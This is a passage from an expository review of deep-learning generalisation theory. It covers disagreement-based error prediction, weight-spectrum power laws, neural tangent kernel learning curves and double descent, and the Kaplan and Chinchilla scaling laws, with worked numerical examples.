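Suppose the collection gives each of the ten photographs an 80 per cent chance of being a cat. If it is calibrated, eight of them are cats. A network picked at random has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong on each cat and an 80 per cent chance on each dog, so we expect 8 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.2 errors. Two networks picked at random disagree on a given photograph with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, so we also expect 3.2 disagreements. If we replace 0.8 with any share q, the expected error and disagreement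 rates are both 2q(1 − q). They match because the true labels are split between cats and dogs in the same proportions as a random network's answers, so a network differs from the labels as often, on average, as it differs from another network. If only six of the ten were cats, the collection would be overconfident, and we would expect 4.4 errors but still only 3.2 disagreements.

The proof holds for any kind of learner and any test data on which the collection is calibrated. Jiang and colleagues also prove that the gap between error and disagreement can't exceed a certain measure of miscalibration. That measure was about 0.05 for networks with different training examples and about 0.10 for networks that differed only in their seed, which fits the larger gaps in the last two rows of the table. The gaps were only 0.01 to 0.03, so the limit is loose.

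### A condition as hard to check as the error

*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) gives a much shorter proof, which makes the argument look less impressive. The disagreement rate is the error the collection would have if its own probabilities were correct. Calibration in the required sense means that these probabilities are correct on average, so the equality between disagreement and test error follows almost immediately. Kirsch and Gal also call the method circular, because checking calibration on new data requires labels, and with those labels we could measure the test error directly. Jiang and colleagues accept this and added it to their paper as a caveat, but they think calibration is a safe assumption when the new data come from the same source.

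Kirsch and Gal tested the calibration assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration grew worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, even when those images came from the original source, but test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement. The relationship therefore seems to hold more widely than the proposed explanation for it. Disagreement can match test error without calibration, because overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others. The theorem also concerns averages over many networks, but in practice one pair is enough to predict test error, even though a collection of two is badly calibrated.

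Disagreement can also fail to predict test error when labels are noisy. Suppose a fifth of all labels, in training and test data alike, are wrong at random. A nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new input the label of the most similar training example, copies this noise. Two such rules with separate, very large training sets differ on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 per cent of inputs, and each has an error of 32 per cent. A learner that averages the noise away always gives the clean answer, so two copies of it never disagree, but each has an error of 20 per cent. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) proves in general that disagreement tracks the excess error, meaning the error beyond what the best possible classifier would make. In the paper's main example, that classifier is wrong 15 per cent of the time. Random forests, which average many decision trees, came within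 a percentage point of that error rate but disagreed on only about 1 per cent of inputs. CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels, so the excess error and the total error are nearly the same there.

The calibration argument mostly replaces the question of why networks generalise with the question of why networks trained with different seeds form a calibrated collection. Jiang and colleagues say they have not proved that. Nagarajan's doctoral thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), presents the method as an empirical technique for estimating generalisation, which seems the right description.

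Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, come closer to giving a mechanism. They recorded which features networks trained with different seeds learn from the data, and built a simplified model of the process. In that model, they can calculate the accuracy of one network and the agreement between two, and these come out equal. They can also construct plausible sources of data for which this equality fails. Their explanation is a claim about training that could be tested by changing how features are distributed in the data, but it rests on the model's assumptions about features. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out that the original work on disagreement gives no conditions under which separately trained models will agree.

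### When the data change

Disagreement would be most valuable under distribution shift, when new data differ from the training data and have not yet been labelled. Jiang and colleagues tested this on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, using networks already trained on ImageNet. Networks then trained on cartoons had an error of 25.6 per cent on paintings and disagreed on 25.3 per cent of them. Networks trained on photographs had an error of 71.8 per cent on sketches but disagreed on only 25.0 per cent, so disagreement underestimated their error by 46.8 percentage points. Miscalibration was also far larger in the second case (0.85 against 0.11), as the theory requires, but measuring it requires labels.

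For many kinds of distribution shift, if we plot the accuracy of many networks on the new data against their accuracy on the original data, the points lie close to a straight line. Christina Baek and colleagues found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) that when this happens, the agreement between pairs of networks on the new data, plotted against their agreement on the original data, also lies on a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. We can find this second line without labels for the new data and then use it to predict accuracy.

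Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90 per cent of the original inputs and 70 per cent of the new ones, and another pair agrees on 94 and 76 per cent. The line through these points is new = 1.5 × old − 65, so a network with 92 per cent accuracy on the original data should score about 73 per cent on the new data. The actual method first stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. If the agreement points do not fall on a line, the researcher knows not to trust the forecast. This check needs no labels, unlike a check of calibration.

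Baek and colleagues found that the shared slope and intercept are specific to neural networks, and they left the reason to later work. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods of predicting performance under shift, including the one from Baek and colleagues, on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Most methods did well on artificially corrupted images, which earlier studies had usually tested, but they generally failed on natural shifts, such as pictures from cameras in new locations.

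### Accuracy from 56 numbers

Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, predicted test accuracy without using labels or inputs. They trained about 120,000 small image networks, 30,000 on each of four datasets, with the same 4,970-weight design and widely varying training settings. They described each network by 56 numbers: the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three quartiles of the connection weights and of the biases (constants added to each unit's input) in each of its four layers. They then trained a second model, made of many small decision trees, to predict accuracy from these numbers, and tested it on networks it had not seen.

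On a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, a model that predicted networks' accuracy from their weights alone reached an R² of 0.984, so its squared errors added up to 1.6 per cent of those from always guessing the average accuracy. Predicting from the training settings gave an R² of 0.934, so the weights carried additional information. The model could also rank networks trained on a dataset that was not used to fit it, with a Kendall's correlation between 0.60 and 0.80.

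These results are weak evidence about generalisation, as Unterthiner and colleagues acknowledge. Their networks were too small to overfit, so training and test accuracy were almost equal, and many networks had barely learned anything. The predictor may only have been detecting whether training had succeeded. Unterthiner and colleagues also used a version of the predictor to rank 216 larger networks that could overfit. Its correlation with test accuracy was between 0.28 and 0.59, depending on the width of the networks, whereas the correlation for training accuracy alone was between 0.64 and 0.83.

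Unterthiner and colleagues looked for a simple rule behind the predictions and found no consistent one. The 56 statistics cannot be what makes a network accurate. If we shuffled the connection weights within each layer, every mean and quartile would stay the same, and so would the predicted accuracy, but the network would almost certainly do no better than guessing. The statistics and the accuracy probably both depend on how well training went.

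### Power laws in the weights

In work that began in 2018, Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed a more specific statistic. They take the table of weights in one layer, multiply it by its transpose, and calculate the eigenvalues of the result. Each eigenvalue is the square of a factor by which the layer stretches its input in some direction. If the weights of a large layer were independent random numbers of similar size, the eigenvalues would lie in a band with a sharp upper edge. In trained layers, Martin and Mahoney found a long tail of much larger eigenvalues. They describe this tail with a power law, in which the density of eigenvalues at λ is proportional to λ^−α, so a smaller α means a heavier tail.

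To fit the exponent, one chooses a value λ_min where the tail begins and applies a standard formula to the n eigenvalues from there upwards:

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λ_i/λ_min)

For a tail of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the logarithms add up to 4.16, so α is 1 + 4/4.16, or about 2.0. For a tail of 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2, they add up to 1.28, so α is about 4.1. Software tries different starting points for the tail and keeps the one whose fitted curve is closest to the data. Averaging α over the layers gives a score for the network. A variant called AlphaHat multiplies each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue before averaging.

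In 2021, Martin, Tongsu Peng and Mahoney applied these scores to hundreds of published image and language networks without using any training or test data. Within a series of related networks, a lower score generally went with a higher reported accuracy. Measures of the overall size of the weights also predicted accuracy well among well-trained networks, but they often failed to distinguish these networks from poorly trained ones, and the exponents were much better at this.

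Published networks are a weak test because the later and larger members of a series are usually more accurate, so any number that changes steadily with size will track accuracy. Martin and Mahoney had this problem when they analysed networks from the 2020 prediction contest. The exponent ranked networks of the same depth well but could do badly when they pooled different depths, while measures of the size of the weights ranked the pooled networks well but could do badly at a single depth.

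The fitted exponent α also has a standard error of about (α − 1)/√n, where n is the number of eigenvalues in the tail. For 50 eigenvalues and an α of 3, the error is 0.28, which may exceed the difference in α between two networks. Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman, who set out this fitting method in 2009, warned that other distributions can look like power laws over a limited range. The exponent could still be a useful summary of a tail that isn't a power law, but a theory that derives a power law would then be explaining a distribution the eigenvalues don't follow.

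Multiplying a whole layer by a constant leaves α unchanged, which is an advantage over norms. But α is still sensitive to the kind of rescaling that Dinh and colleagues used to argue against sharpness. Rescaling each unit by a different factor can greatly change the layer's eigenvalues, and therefore α, without changing the network's outputs. At best, α indicates some other property of the networks that ordinary training produces.

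### A partly derived theory

Martin and Christopher Hinrichs set out to derive the exponents in *SETOL* (2025), short for "semi-empirical theory of learning". The name follows quantum chemistry, where chemists take the form of an equation from theory and measure the quantities they cannot calculate. The derivation starts from a standard model in statistical physics, in which a student network learns from a teacher network's answers and physicists calculate how well the student will match the teacher on new inputs. Martin and Hinrichs apply this model to one layer at a time, using the trained layer as the teacher and taking its eigenvalues from the actual network. They then average over possible students with an approximation that is valid when learning involves a lot of randomness. This gives a formula for a layer's quality in terms of its eigenvalues, and they connect the formula to α and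 AlphaHat.

The heavy tail is therefore an assumption of the theory. If the approximations hold, the derivation gives a reason why a layer with such a tail should generalise well. It does not explain why training produces the tail or calculate how the layers work together. Simon and colleagues allow a theory of learning to make interim assumptions about weights, provided that someone eventually explains them from first principles, but the heavy tail still lacks such an explanation. Recovering α is weak evidence for the derivation, because Martin had known for years that α tracked accuracy and built the theory to account for it.

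The derivation adds the condition that, in an ideally trained layer, the eigenvalues in the tail should multiply to about 1. The exponent α should also be close to 2 in such a layer. Martin and Hinrichs report that the two conditions occur together in a small three-layer network and in large published ones, but both could still be by-products of whatever makes the network generalise. A stronger test would change the tail of a trained layer in a way that rescaling units cannot undo, and check whether the test error changes by the amount the formula gives.

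## Kernel theory and the learning curves it predicts

Kernel theory makes its predictions before training, unlike the theory of heavy-tailed layers, which needs eigenvalues from a trained network. It calculates the test error from the architecture, the data and the number of examples, whereas most complexity measures only rank networks. The calculation applies to networks whose weights hardly change during training, as happens in very wide networks set up in a certain way. Many networks in everyday use do not behave like this, and researchers disagree about how much of the theory applies to them.

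### From a wide network to a kernel

The small network described earlier multiplies its input x by two weights, a and b. If the weights change by small amounts Δa and Δb, the output changes by about (bΔa + aΔb)x, which leaves out the much smaller term ΔaΔbx. This approximation is a first-order expansion around the starting weights. It makes the output a linear function of the changes in the weights, although in a network with non-linear units the output can still depend on the input in a complicated way.

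Suppose the output on a training input x′ is too low by r. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes a by ηrbx′ and b by ηrax′, so the output on any other input x rises by ηr(a² + b²)xx′. The factor K(x, x′) = (a² + b²)xx′ therefore measures how much a correction on one input changes the output on another. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, defined the same quantity for larger networks. It is the sum, over all the weights, of the output's sensitivity to each weight at x times its sensitivity to that weight at x′. A kernel is a function that gives the similarity of two inputs, and they named this one the neural tangent kernel.

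In a small network, the kernel depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. Both effects shrink as the network gets wider. A wider network might have m of these pairs of weights side by side, with every weight drawn at random with a variance of 1, and output the sum of the pairs' outputs divided by √m. Its kernel is the average of a² + b² over the pairs, times xx′, which is close to 2xx′ when m is large. To raise the output on the input 1 by 1, gradient descent has to move a typical weight by about 0.5/√m, which is 0.05 with 100 pairs and 0.005 with 10,000. In a wide network, these small movements together raise the output by 1 but barely change the kernel.

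Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers of a fully connected network of any depth become infinitely wide, the kernel at the start of training approaches a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the type of unit and the spread of the starting weights. The kernel then stays the same throughout training. Such a network learns the same function as kernel regression, a method that statisticians had studied for decades. Kernel regression predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to each training input, using coefficients chosen to fit the training answers. A setting called the ridge, written δ, controls how closely the predictions must fit those answers. With δ = 0 the fit is exact, and a larger δ allows some training error but keeps the coefficients smaller.

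### Fast and slow modes

Any kernel learns some functions more easily than others. We can split it into modes, which are functions of the input, each with an eigenvalue λᵢ. If the inputs lie on a circle and the kernel depends only on the distance between them, the modes are waves around the circle, and common kernels give low-frequency waves larger eigenvalues than high-frequency ones. During training, the error in each mode shrinks in proportion to e^(−λᵢt), where t is the training time.

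The six-weight model is linear, so its kernel never changes and we can find its modes by hand. Each training example has a similarity of 2 with itself, 1 with examples that have the same answer and −1 with examples that have the opposite answer. The correct answers to the four examples form a mode with eigenvalue 5, and the other three modes have eigenvalue 1. When training has reduced the error on the correct answers to 1 per cent of its starting value, a labelling made up of the other three modes would still have 40 per cent of its error left. Chatterjee and Zielinski describe the same contrast in terms of shared and private pushes.

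### The formula

The learning curve of a method shows how its test error falls as the number of training examples, n, increases. For kernel regression, we can calculate it from the eigenvalues, the ridge and the weight vᵢ² that the target function places on each mode. The first step is to find the number κ that satisfies

n = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ

The fraction Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) is the learnability of mode i, the share of that mode that the regression recovers on average. The expected squared error on new data is then

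test error = n/(n − ΣLᵢ²) × (Σ(1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + noise)

where the noise is the variance of random errors in the labels. The regression learns modes with eigenvalues far above κ almost completely and misses most of those far below it. More data lowers κ.

Suppose a kernel has ten modes with eigenvalue 1 and a thousand with eigenvalue 0.001, and we have 100 examples, no ridge and no noise. Solving the first equation gives κ ≈ 0.010. Each large mode then has a learnability of 0.99, and each small mode has a learnability of 0.09. The factor in front of the bracket is 1.22. If the target consists of one large mode with a weight of 1, the error is about 0.0001. If it consists of one small mode with the same weight, the error is about 1.01, slightly worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. With 500 examples the error on the small mode falls to 0.52, and with 1,000 it falls to 0.01.

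The learnabilities in this example add up to 9.9 + 90.1 = 100, the number of training examples. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, proved that without a ridge the learnabilities of every kernel add up to the number of training examples. A kernel that is better at learning some functions must therefore be worse at others. They used this to show that every kernel of a certain class, which includes the neural tangent kernels of fully connected networks, is bad at learning whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. For strings of 21 bits, reducing the error to 0.25 takes at least half a million examples, a quarter of all such strings.

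The law about the total is exact, but the formula for the test error is not fully proved. Its derivation assumes that replacing the kernel's features with independent random numbers from a bell curve would not change the result. Peter Sollich had derived an estimate of this kind by 2001. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, reached the same result with a different technique, the replica method, which physicists developed for disordered materials. The agreement makes an algebra mistake unlikely, but it does not test the assumption about the features, because comparable derivations make a similar one.

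### Double descent

The factor n/(n − ΣLᵢ²) also accounts for double descent, a pattern that puzzled researchers and that Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named in 2019. As a model grows or receives more data, its test error may fall, rise to a peak near the point where the model can only just fit every training example, and then fall again. The formula produces this pattern in a simple case with a hundred modes of equal eigenvalue, a target of total weight 1, label noise of 0.1 and no ridge.

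| Training examples | Learnability of each mode | Factor | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 90 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 100 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |

With 99 examples, the regression has almost no freedom in how it fits them, so it needs extreme coefficients to match the noise in their labels. With 200 examples, it can't fit all the noise, and the random errors largely average out. Without noise, the error would fall steadily to zero at 100 examples.

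A ridge removes the peak. Canatar and colleagues calculate the best ridge for a given level of noise. In this example it is δ = 10, which reduces the error at 99 examples from 10 to 0.37. Extra modes with small eigenvalues have a similar effect. In the earlier example with two groups of modes, the factor at ten examples is only 2.1, because the thousand small modes take up 2.7 of the ten units of learnability. There would be a peak if the ten large modes used up all ten units. Surplus capacity spread over many weak modes therefore protects this method from overfitting, which is the opposite of what one would expect from counting parameters.

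### The renormalised ridge

Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, trace these effects to a single cause, the random differences between the feature correlations in a finite training set and those in the source of the data. On average, the regression learns the same function as it would from unlimited data with a larger ridge. In the case with 99 examples and δ = 10, the ridge per example is 10/99, or 0.10, but the larger ridge, κ, is 0.38, so sampling has multiplied the ridge by 3.7. Physicists call such a change renormalisation because a few adjusted parameters account for the effect of many random details, as in the theory of critical points.

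Test error is training error multiplied by the square of the same number. In this example the square is 14, so a training error of 0.027 corresponds to a test error of 0.37. Atanasov and colleagues derive such relations in a few lines using the S-transform, a tool from random matrix theory, and extend them to models that pass the inputs through a layer of fixed random features. In some of these models, the randomness of the features limits accuracy even when there are many more parameters than training examples.

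The paper appeared in a journal in 2026 and attracted wide press coverage. Spektrum's *ChatGPT, Claude und Co* said in its headline that the puzzle of language models was solved, but in its text called the result a possible explanation. It also said that the physicists had studied a simplified neural network. The model is ridge regression, as Europa Press reported, and has no hidden layers that change during training. Pehlevan told reporters that random fluctuations can stabilise learning, and suggested that this might be why large networks avoid overfitting. In ridge regression, the fluctuations enlarge the effective ridge, but they also cause the peak in double descent when the original ridge is too small. The calculation does not test whether they stabilise a deep network in the same way.

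### Tests on real data

Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on handwritten digits with the neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network. The error fell much faster for telling 0s from 1s than for telling 8s from 9s, and both curves closely matched the formula. The kernel had nearly the same eigenvalues on the two tasks, but the first task had more of its weight on modes with large eigenvalues, a property they call task-model alignment. They found similar agreement on CIFAR-10 with another kernel, and when they added noise to the labels, the predicted peak appeared.

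These experiments tested kernel regression, and the match with actual networks is more limited. Canatar and colleagues trained a network with 50,000 hidden units on artificial data, and its error followed the formula until the training set became large enough for the effects of finite width to become important. Simon, Dickens and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 500 units on artificial tasks and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found good agreement. In one experiment, the agreement held even for networks only 20 units wide.

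The formula requires knowing how much weight the target places on each mode. Researchers estimate these weights from a large labelled dataset, so the formula does not forecast the error on a task with only a few examples. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, avoided this problem with generalised cross-validation, a 1978 method that needs only the training set. It estimates κ from the kernel's values on the training inputs, then multiplies the training error by the factor that was 14 in the example above.

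The kernels came from five residual networks with 18 to 101 layers, one with random weights and four pretrained on ImageNet. The experiments used each kernel for regression on new sets of images, varying the ridge penalty and the number of examples. The table compares the paper's estimates with two alternatives, one based only on the eigenvalues and the other on the size of the fitted coefficients.

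| Images and network | Cross-validation estimate | Eigenvalues only | Size of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 18 layers, untrained | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 |
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 |
| CIFAR-100, 34 layers | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 |
| Flowers, 50 layers | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 |
| Food, 101 layers | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 |

The figures are correlations with the true test error. More than 90 per cent of the cross-validation estimates also came within 9 per cent of that error, including cases where the training error was much lower. The size of the coefficients correlated with the test error in the wrong direction, because it grows with the training set while the error falls. Nagarajan and Kolter had found the same problem with bounds for deep networks, and here it appears in a linear method. Wei and colleagues proved that the cross-validation estimate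 is accurate whenever the training data satisfy a certain random matrix law. They could not verify this law directly on images, but they confirmed some of its measurable consequences.

Few theories in this field predict test error as accurately as kernel theory. But its predictions were for regression with a network's kernel, and training the whole network gave better results. On CIFAR-100, kernel regression misclassified 19.0 per cent of test images, against 15.9 per cent for a network with all its weights trained. On photographs of food, the figures were 21.3 and 15.3 per cent.

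### Lazy and rich training

When the kernel stays fixed, the hidden layers respond to each input almost the same way after training as before. This means there is no feature learning, the process by which a network changes how it represents its inputs during training. Researchers call this lazy training, and they call it rich training when the representations change substantially.

A fixed kernel can need far more data than a network that learns features. Suppose the inputs have 100 dimensions and the target is a cubic pattern along one direction. There are about 170,000 independent cubic patterns in that space. The neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network treats all directions alike, so it needs on the order of 170,000 examples to learn any one of them. Specifying the direction takes only 100 numbers, and a network in rich training can turn its first-layer weights towards that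 direction. Simon, Kunin and colleagues list several proofs that non-linear networks learn targets of this kind from fewer examples than kernel methods need.

Infinite width makes training lazy only under some scalings of the output. In the network with m pairs of weights, we divided the sum of the outputs by √m. If we divide by m instead, a typical weight has to move by about 0.5 to raise the output by 1, whatever the width, so the kernel changes during training even in an infinitely wide network. Similar scaling has the same effect in deep networks, and theorists now widely accept that infinitely wide networks can learn features.

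Scaling the output has the same effect in a network of ordinary size. Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues trained a network with 200 hidden units to match the output of one with three, and Simon, Kunin and colleagues repeated the experiment. When the output was scaled down by a factor of ten, the weights grew and clustered around the three directions that the smaller network used. When it was scaled up by a factor of 30, the weights hardly moved, although the training loss still fell. The experiment intervenes on the training mechanism, because changing one number switches feature learning on or off in the same architecture.

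### What theories of rich training predict

The network with two weights also shows how rich training differs from lazy training. Let its output on the input 1 be s = ab, and let the correct answer be s\*. With very small training steps, s changes at the rate (a² + b²)(s\* − s), where a² + b² is the neural tangent kernel. In lazy training the kernel is constant, so the error shrinks exponentially from the start. If a and b start equal and very small, the kernel is 2s, so learning begins slowly, speeds up as the output grows, and slows down again near the correct answer.

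Now suppose a task has two separate parts, with correct answers 4 and 1, and the network's output on each starts at 0.001. The output on the larger part reaches half its correct answer at time 1.0, when the output on the smaller part is only 0.008. The smaller part reaches its halfway point at time 3.5. With a fixed kernel of 2 and outputs starting from zero, both parts would reach halfway at time 0.35. In rich training, the order of learning therefore depends on the task, and the loss can fall in steps separated by plateaus.

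Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli derived this behaviour in 2014 for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no non-linear units. The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs and starting weights that match the structure of the task. Non-linear networks often learn in a similar order, from simpler functions to more complex ones. Simon, Kunin and colleagues point out that smaller starting weights, greater depth and penalties on large weights strengthen the tendency to learn a few strong components first.

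Theorists have also solved some non-linear models. For targets that depend on a few directions in the input, they can calculate how quickly the first-layer weights turn towards those directions, or the lowest error that any learner could reach with a given amount of data. For two-layer networks whose units square their inputs, they have formulas for the course of training and the final error. These calculations usually assume that the inputs follow a bell curve in every direction, which photographs and text do not. Simon, Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that each model captures only part of what non-linear networks do, and that no unified framework has emerged. No result for the rich regime yet matches the kernel formula, which covers any target and makes accurate predictions on real images.

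### Explaining a real network with an idealised one

The kernel explanation assumes infinite width, but it can still apply to real networks. Simon, Kunin and colleagues compare the infinite-width limit to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for an infinite number of particles and use for real containers of gas. The comparison is fair when a finite network behaves more like the limit as it gets wider, as it did in the experiments with artificial data. But the same finite network can approach either of two limits as it widens, depending on how we scale its output, and in one of them the kernel changes during training. We can't determine from the infinite-width derivation which limit a particular network is near, so we have to measure how much its kernel or hidden representations change during training.

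Some real training does seem to be nearly lazy. Simon, Kunin and colleagues cite evidence of this in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained language model to a particular task. In such cases kernel theory describes the training mechanism itself, and it passes Woodward's test because the formula gives the new error if we change the labels to place more weight on modes with small eigenvalues.

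For networks that learn features, the theory can still show how a phenomenon could arise. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found in 2020 that, after a fixed number of training steps, test error was almost the same for small and large training sets, as long as the network had not yet fitted the small set. Simon, Dickens and colleagues explain this by treating a short training time as a large ridge. While that ridge is the main thing keeping κ high, adding data makes little difference. After enough training, the number of examples determines κ instead. They compared a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with kernel regression on a two-class version of MNIST, and the curves had the same shape. This is weaker evidence than an accurate numerical prediction, because another mechanism could also produce curves of that shape.

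Batterman's standard also requires us to show that the details left out do not affect the behaviour being explained. This is plausible for double descent, since the peak appears in linear regression, kernel methods and deep networks. But we know that feature learning affects how much data a network needs, so a model without it cannot fully explain that requirement.

Wei and colleagues found that the kernels of networks pretrained on ImageNet had eigenvalues that fell off more slowly than those of untrained networks, although one might expect training to concentrate most of the information in a few modes. The slower decay on its own would make the test error worse, but the pretrained kernels did better because their modes with large eigenvalues matched the new tasks more closely. The formula correctly predicts the benefit of this match from the trained kernel. It cannot explain how training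 on ImageNet produced the match, because that is feature learning, which a theory with a fixed kernel cannot describe.

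## Scaling laws and the rival mechanisms behind them

Language models learn features, so kernel theory does not predict their performance well. Engineers instead predict it with scaling laws, fitted formulas, usually power laws, that relate a network's loss to its size, the amount of training data or the computing power used to train it. Engineers have used these formulas to make some of the most expensive decisions in the field, although nobody has established why they hold. Theorists have proposed several mechanisms, and more than one can produce the same curve.

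### Two formulas

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers (the design behind current language models) with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When there was plenty of data, the test loss depended on the number of weights N as

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³/N)^0.076

When the network was large and data were scarce, it depended on the number of training tokens D as

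L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³/D)^0.095

A power law appears as a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, and the exponent gives the slope. Doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, so halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many weights. The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. On other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount and fell at nearly the same rate.

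According to these formulas, a big enough network with enough data would have almost no loss, which is impossible because nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues also found that their trends would eventually contradict one another. At around 10,000 petaflop-days of computing (a petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day), the loss predicted from computing power would fall below the lowest loss possible with the available data. They gave this figure an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way and thought that scale was still many orders of magnitude away. Within two years DeepMind had used about 6,700 petaflop-days to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights.

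Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, and the other two terms are the loss added by having a finite network and finite data. They fitted the five constants to the final losses of over 400 models, using an error measure that limits the influence of outliers, and got E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285. For Gopher, which trained on 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.22 ≈ 1.97, so most of the avoidable loss comes from too little data.

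### How large a model to train

Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so a fixed amount of compute forces a choice between a larger network and more data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best network size grows as compute to the power 0.73. By their estimate, a network trained with ten times the compute should be about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, which implies that size and data should each grow about threefold for the same increase in compute.

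In one method, Hoffmann and colleagues trained networks of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and found the size with the lowest loss at each. The largest budget was 3 × 10²¹ operations, about 1/190 of Gopher's. Extrapolating to Gopher's budget, they concluded that the model should have been about four times smaller and trained on about four times as much data. They then trained such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions, which was more than 7 points higher than Gopher's score.

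This was a successful, novel and risky prediction, since Kaplan and colleagues' formula recommends several hundred billion weights at that budget. But a single comparison could not show that 70 billion was the best size. As *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) points out, Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula gave 40 billion for Gopher's budget, while their fixed-budget method gave 73 billion on a different dataset.

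Hoffmann and colleagues blamed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues on the learning rate, which engineers usually lower gradually over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, so the loss partway through a long run was higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have achieved. This made training on less data look less effective than it was.

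Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found that the schedule made little difference and that most of the disagreement came from how the two teams counted weights. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embeddings, the weights that turn each token into a list of numbers. In Pearce and Song's approximation, embeddings make up about 5 per cent of a network with a billion other weights, half of one with 10 million and over 80 per cent of one with a million. Many of Kaplan's networks were small enough for the omission to change the count substantially.

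Pearce and Song took Hoffmann's formula, simulated networks of the sizes Kaplan had used, and counted only the non-embedding weights. The exponent for the best size was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They also trained five small networks and got 0.49 when they counted all the weights and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Switching from Kaplan's schedule to Hoffmann's raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, although Hoffmann's explanation implies it should fall. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) also rejects that explanation. It attributes the difference to the uncounted compute used by the last layer, a warm-up period that was too long for small networks, and optimiser settings that were not adjusted for size.

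Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings out of their weight counts because this made the trends cleaner. That was sensible if the aim was to describe their own networks, but Pearce and Song showed that, counted this way, the best size does not follow a power law in that range and only appears to over a limited stretch. A theory of why size matters would have given some reason to count one set of weights rather than another. Kaplan and colleagues had no such theory, and they warned in an appendix that without one it was hard to know when to trust their laws.

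### What a good fit leaves open

Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted E as the entropy of text, the unpredictability no model could remove. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a reanalysis by Epoch AI, reconstructed part of their data and refitted the formula. In the new fit, as Pearce and Song report it, E rose from 1.69 to 1.82 and β from 0.285 to 0.366. The predicted loss for Chinchilla increased only from 1.92 to 1.97, because the smaller data term offset most of the rise in E. One can therefore rely on the formula for predictions without trusting its estimate of the entropy of text.

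The floor also helps to explain why Kaplan's size exponent was 0.076 and Hoffmann's was 0.339. If Hoffmann's formula is right and data are unlimited, a network with about 380 million weights has a loss of 2.19, made up of the floor of 1.69 and another 0.50 that shrinks as the network grows. The slope of the total loss on a logarithmic plot is then 0.339 × 0.50/2.19, or 0.077. A straight line fitted near that point would give almost exactly Kaplan's exponent.

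The balance between size and data is just as sensitive to the fit. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best number of tokens per weight scales with the compute budget C as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). A thousandfold increase in budget raises this ratio by about 80 per cent with Hoffmann's constants and lowers it by about 16 per cent with Epoch's. The popular rule of 20 tokens per weight assumes that α and β are equal.

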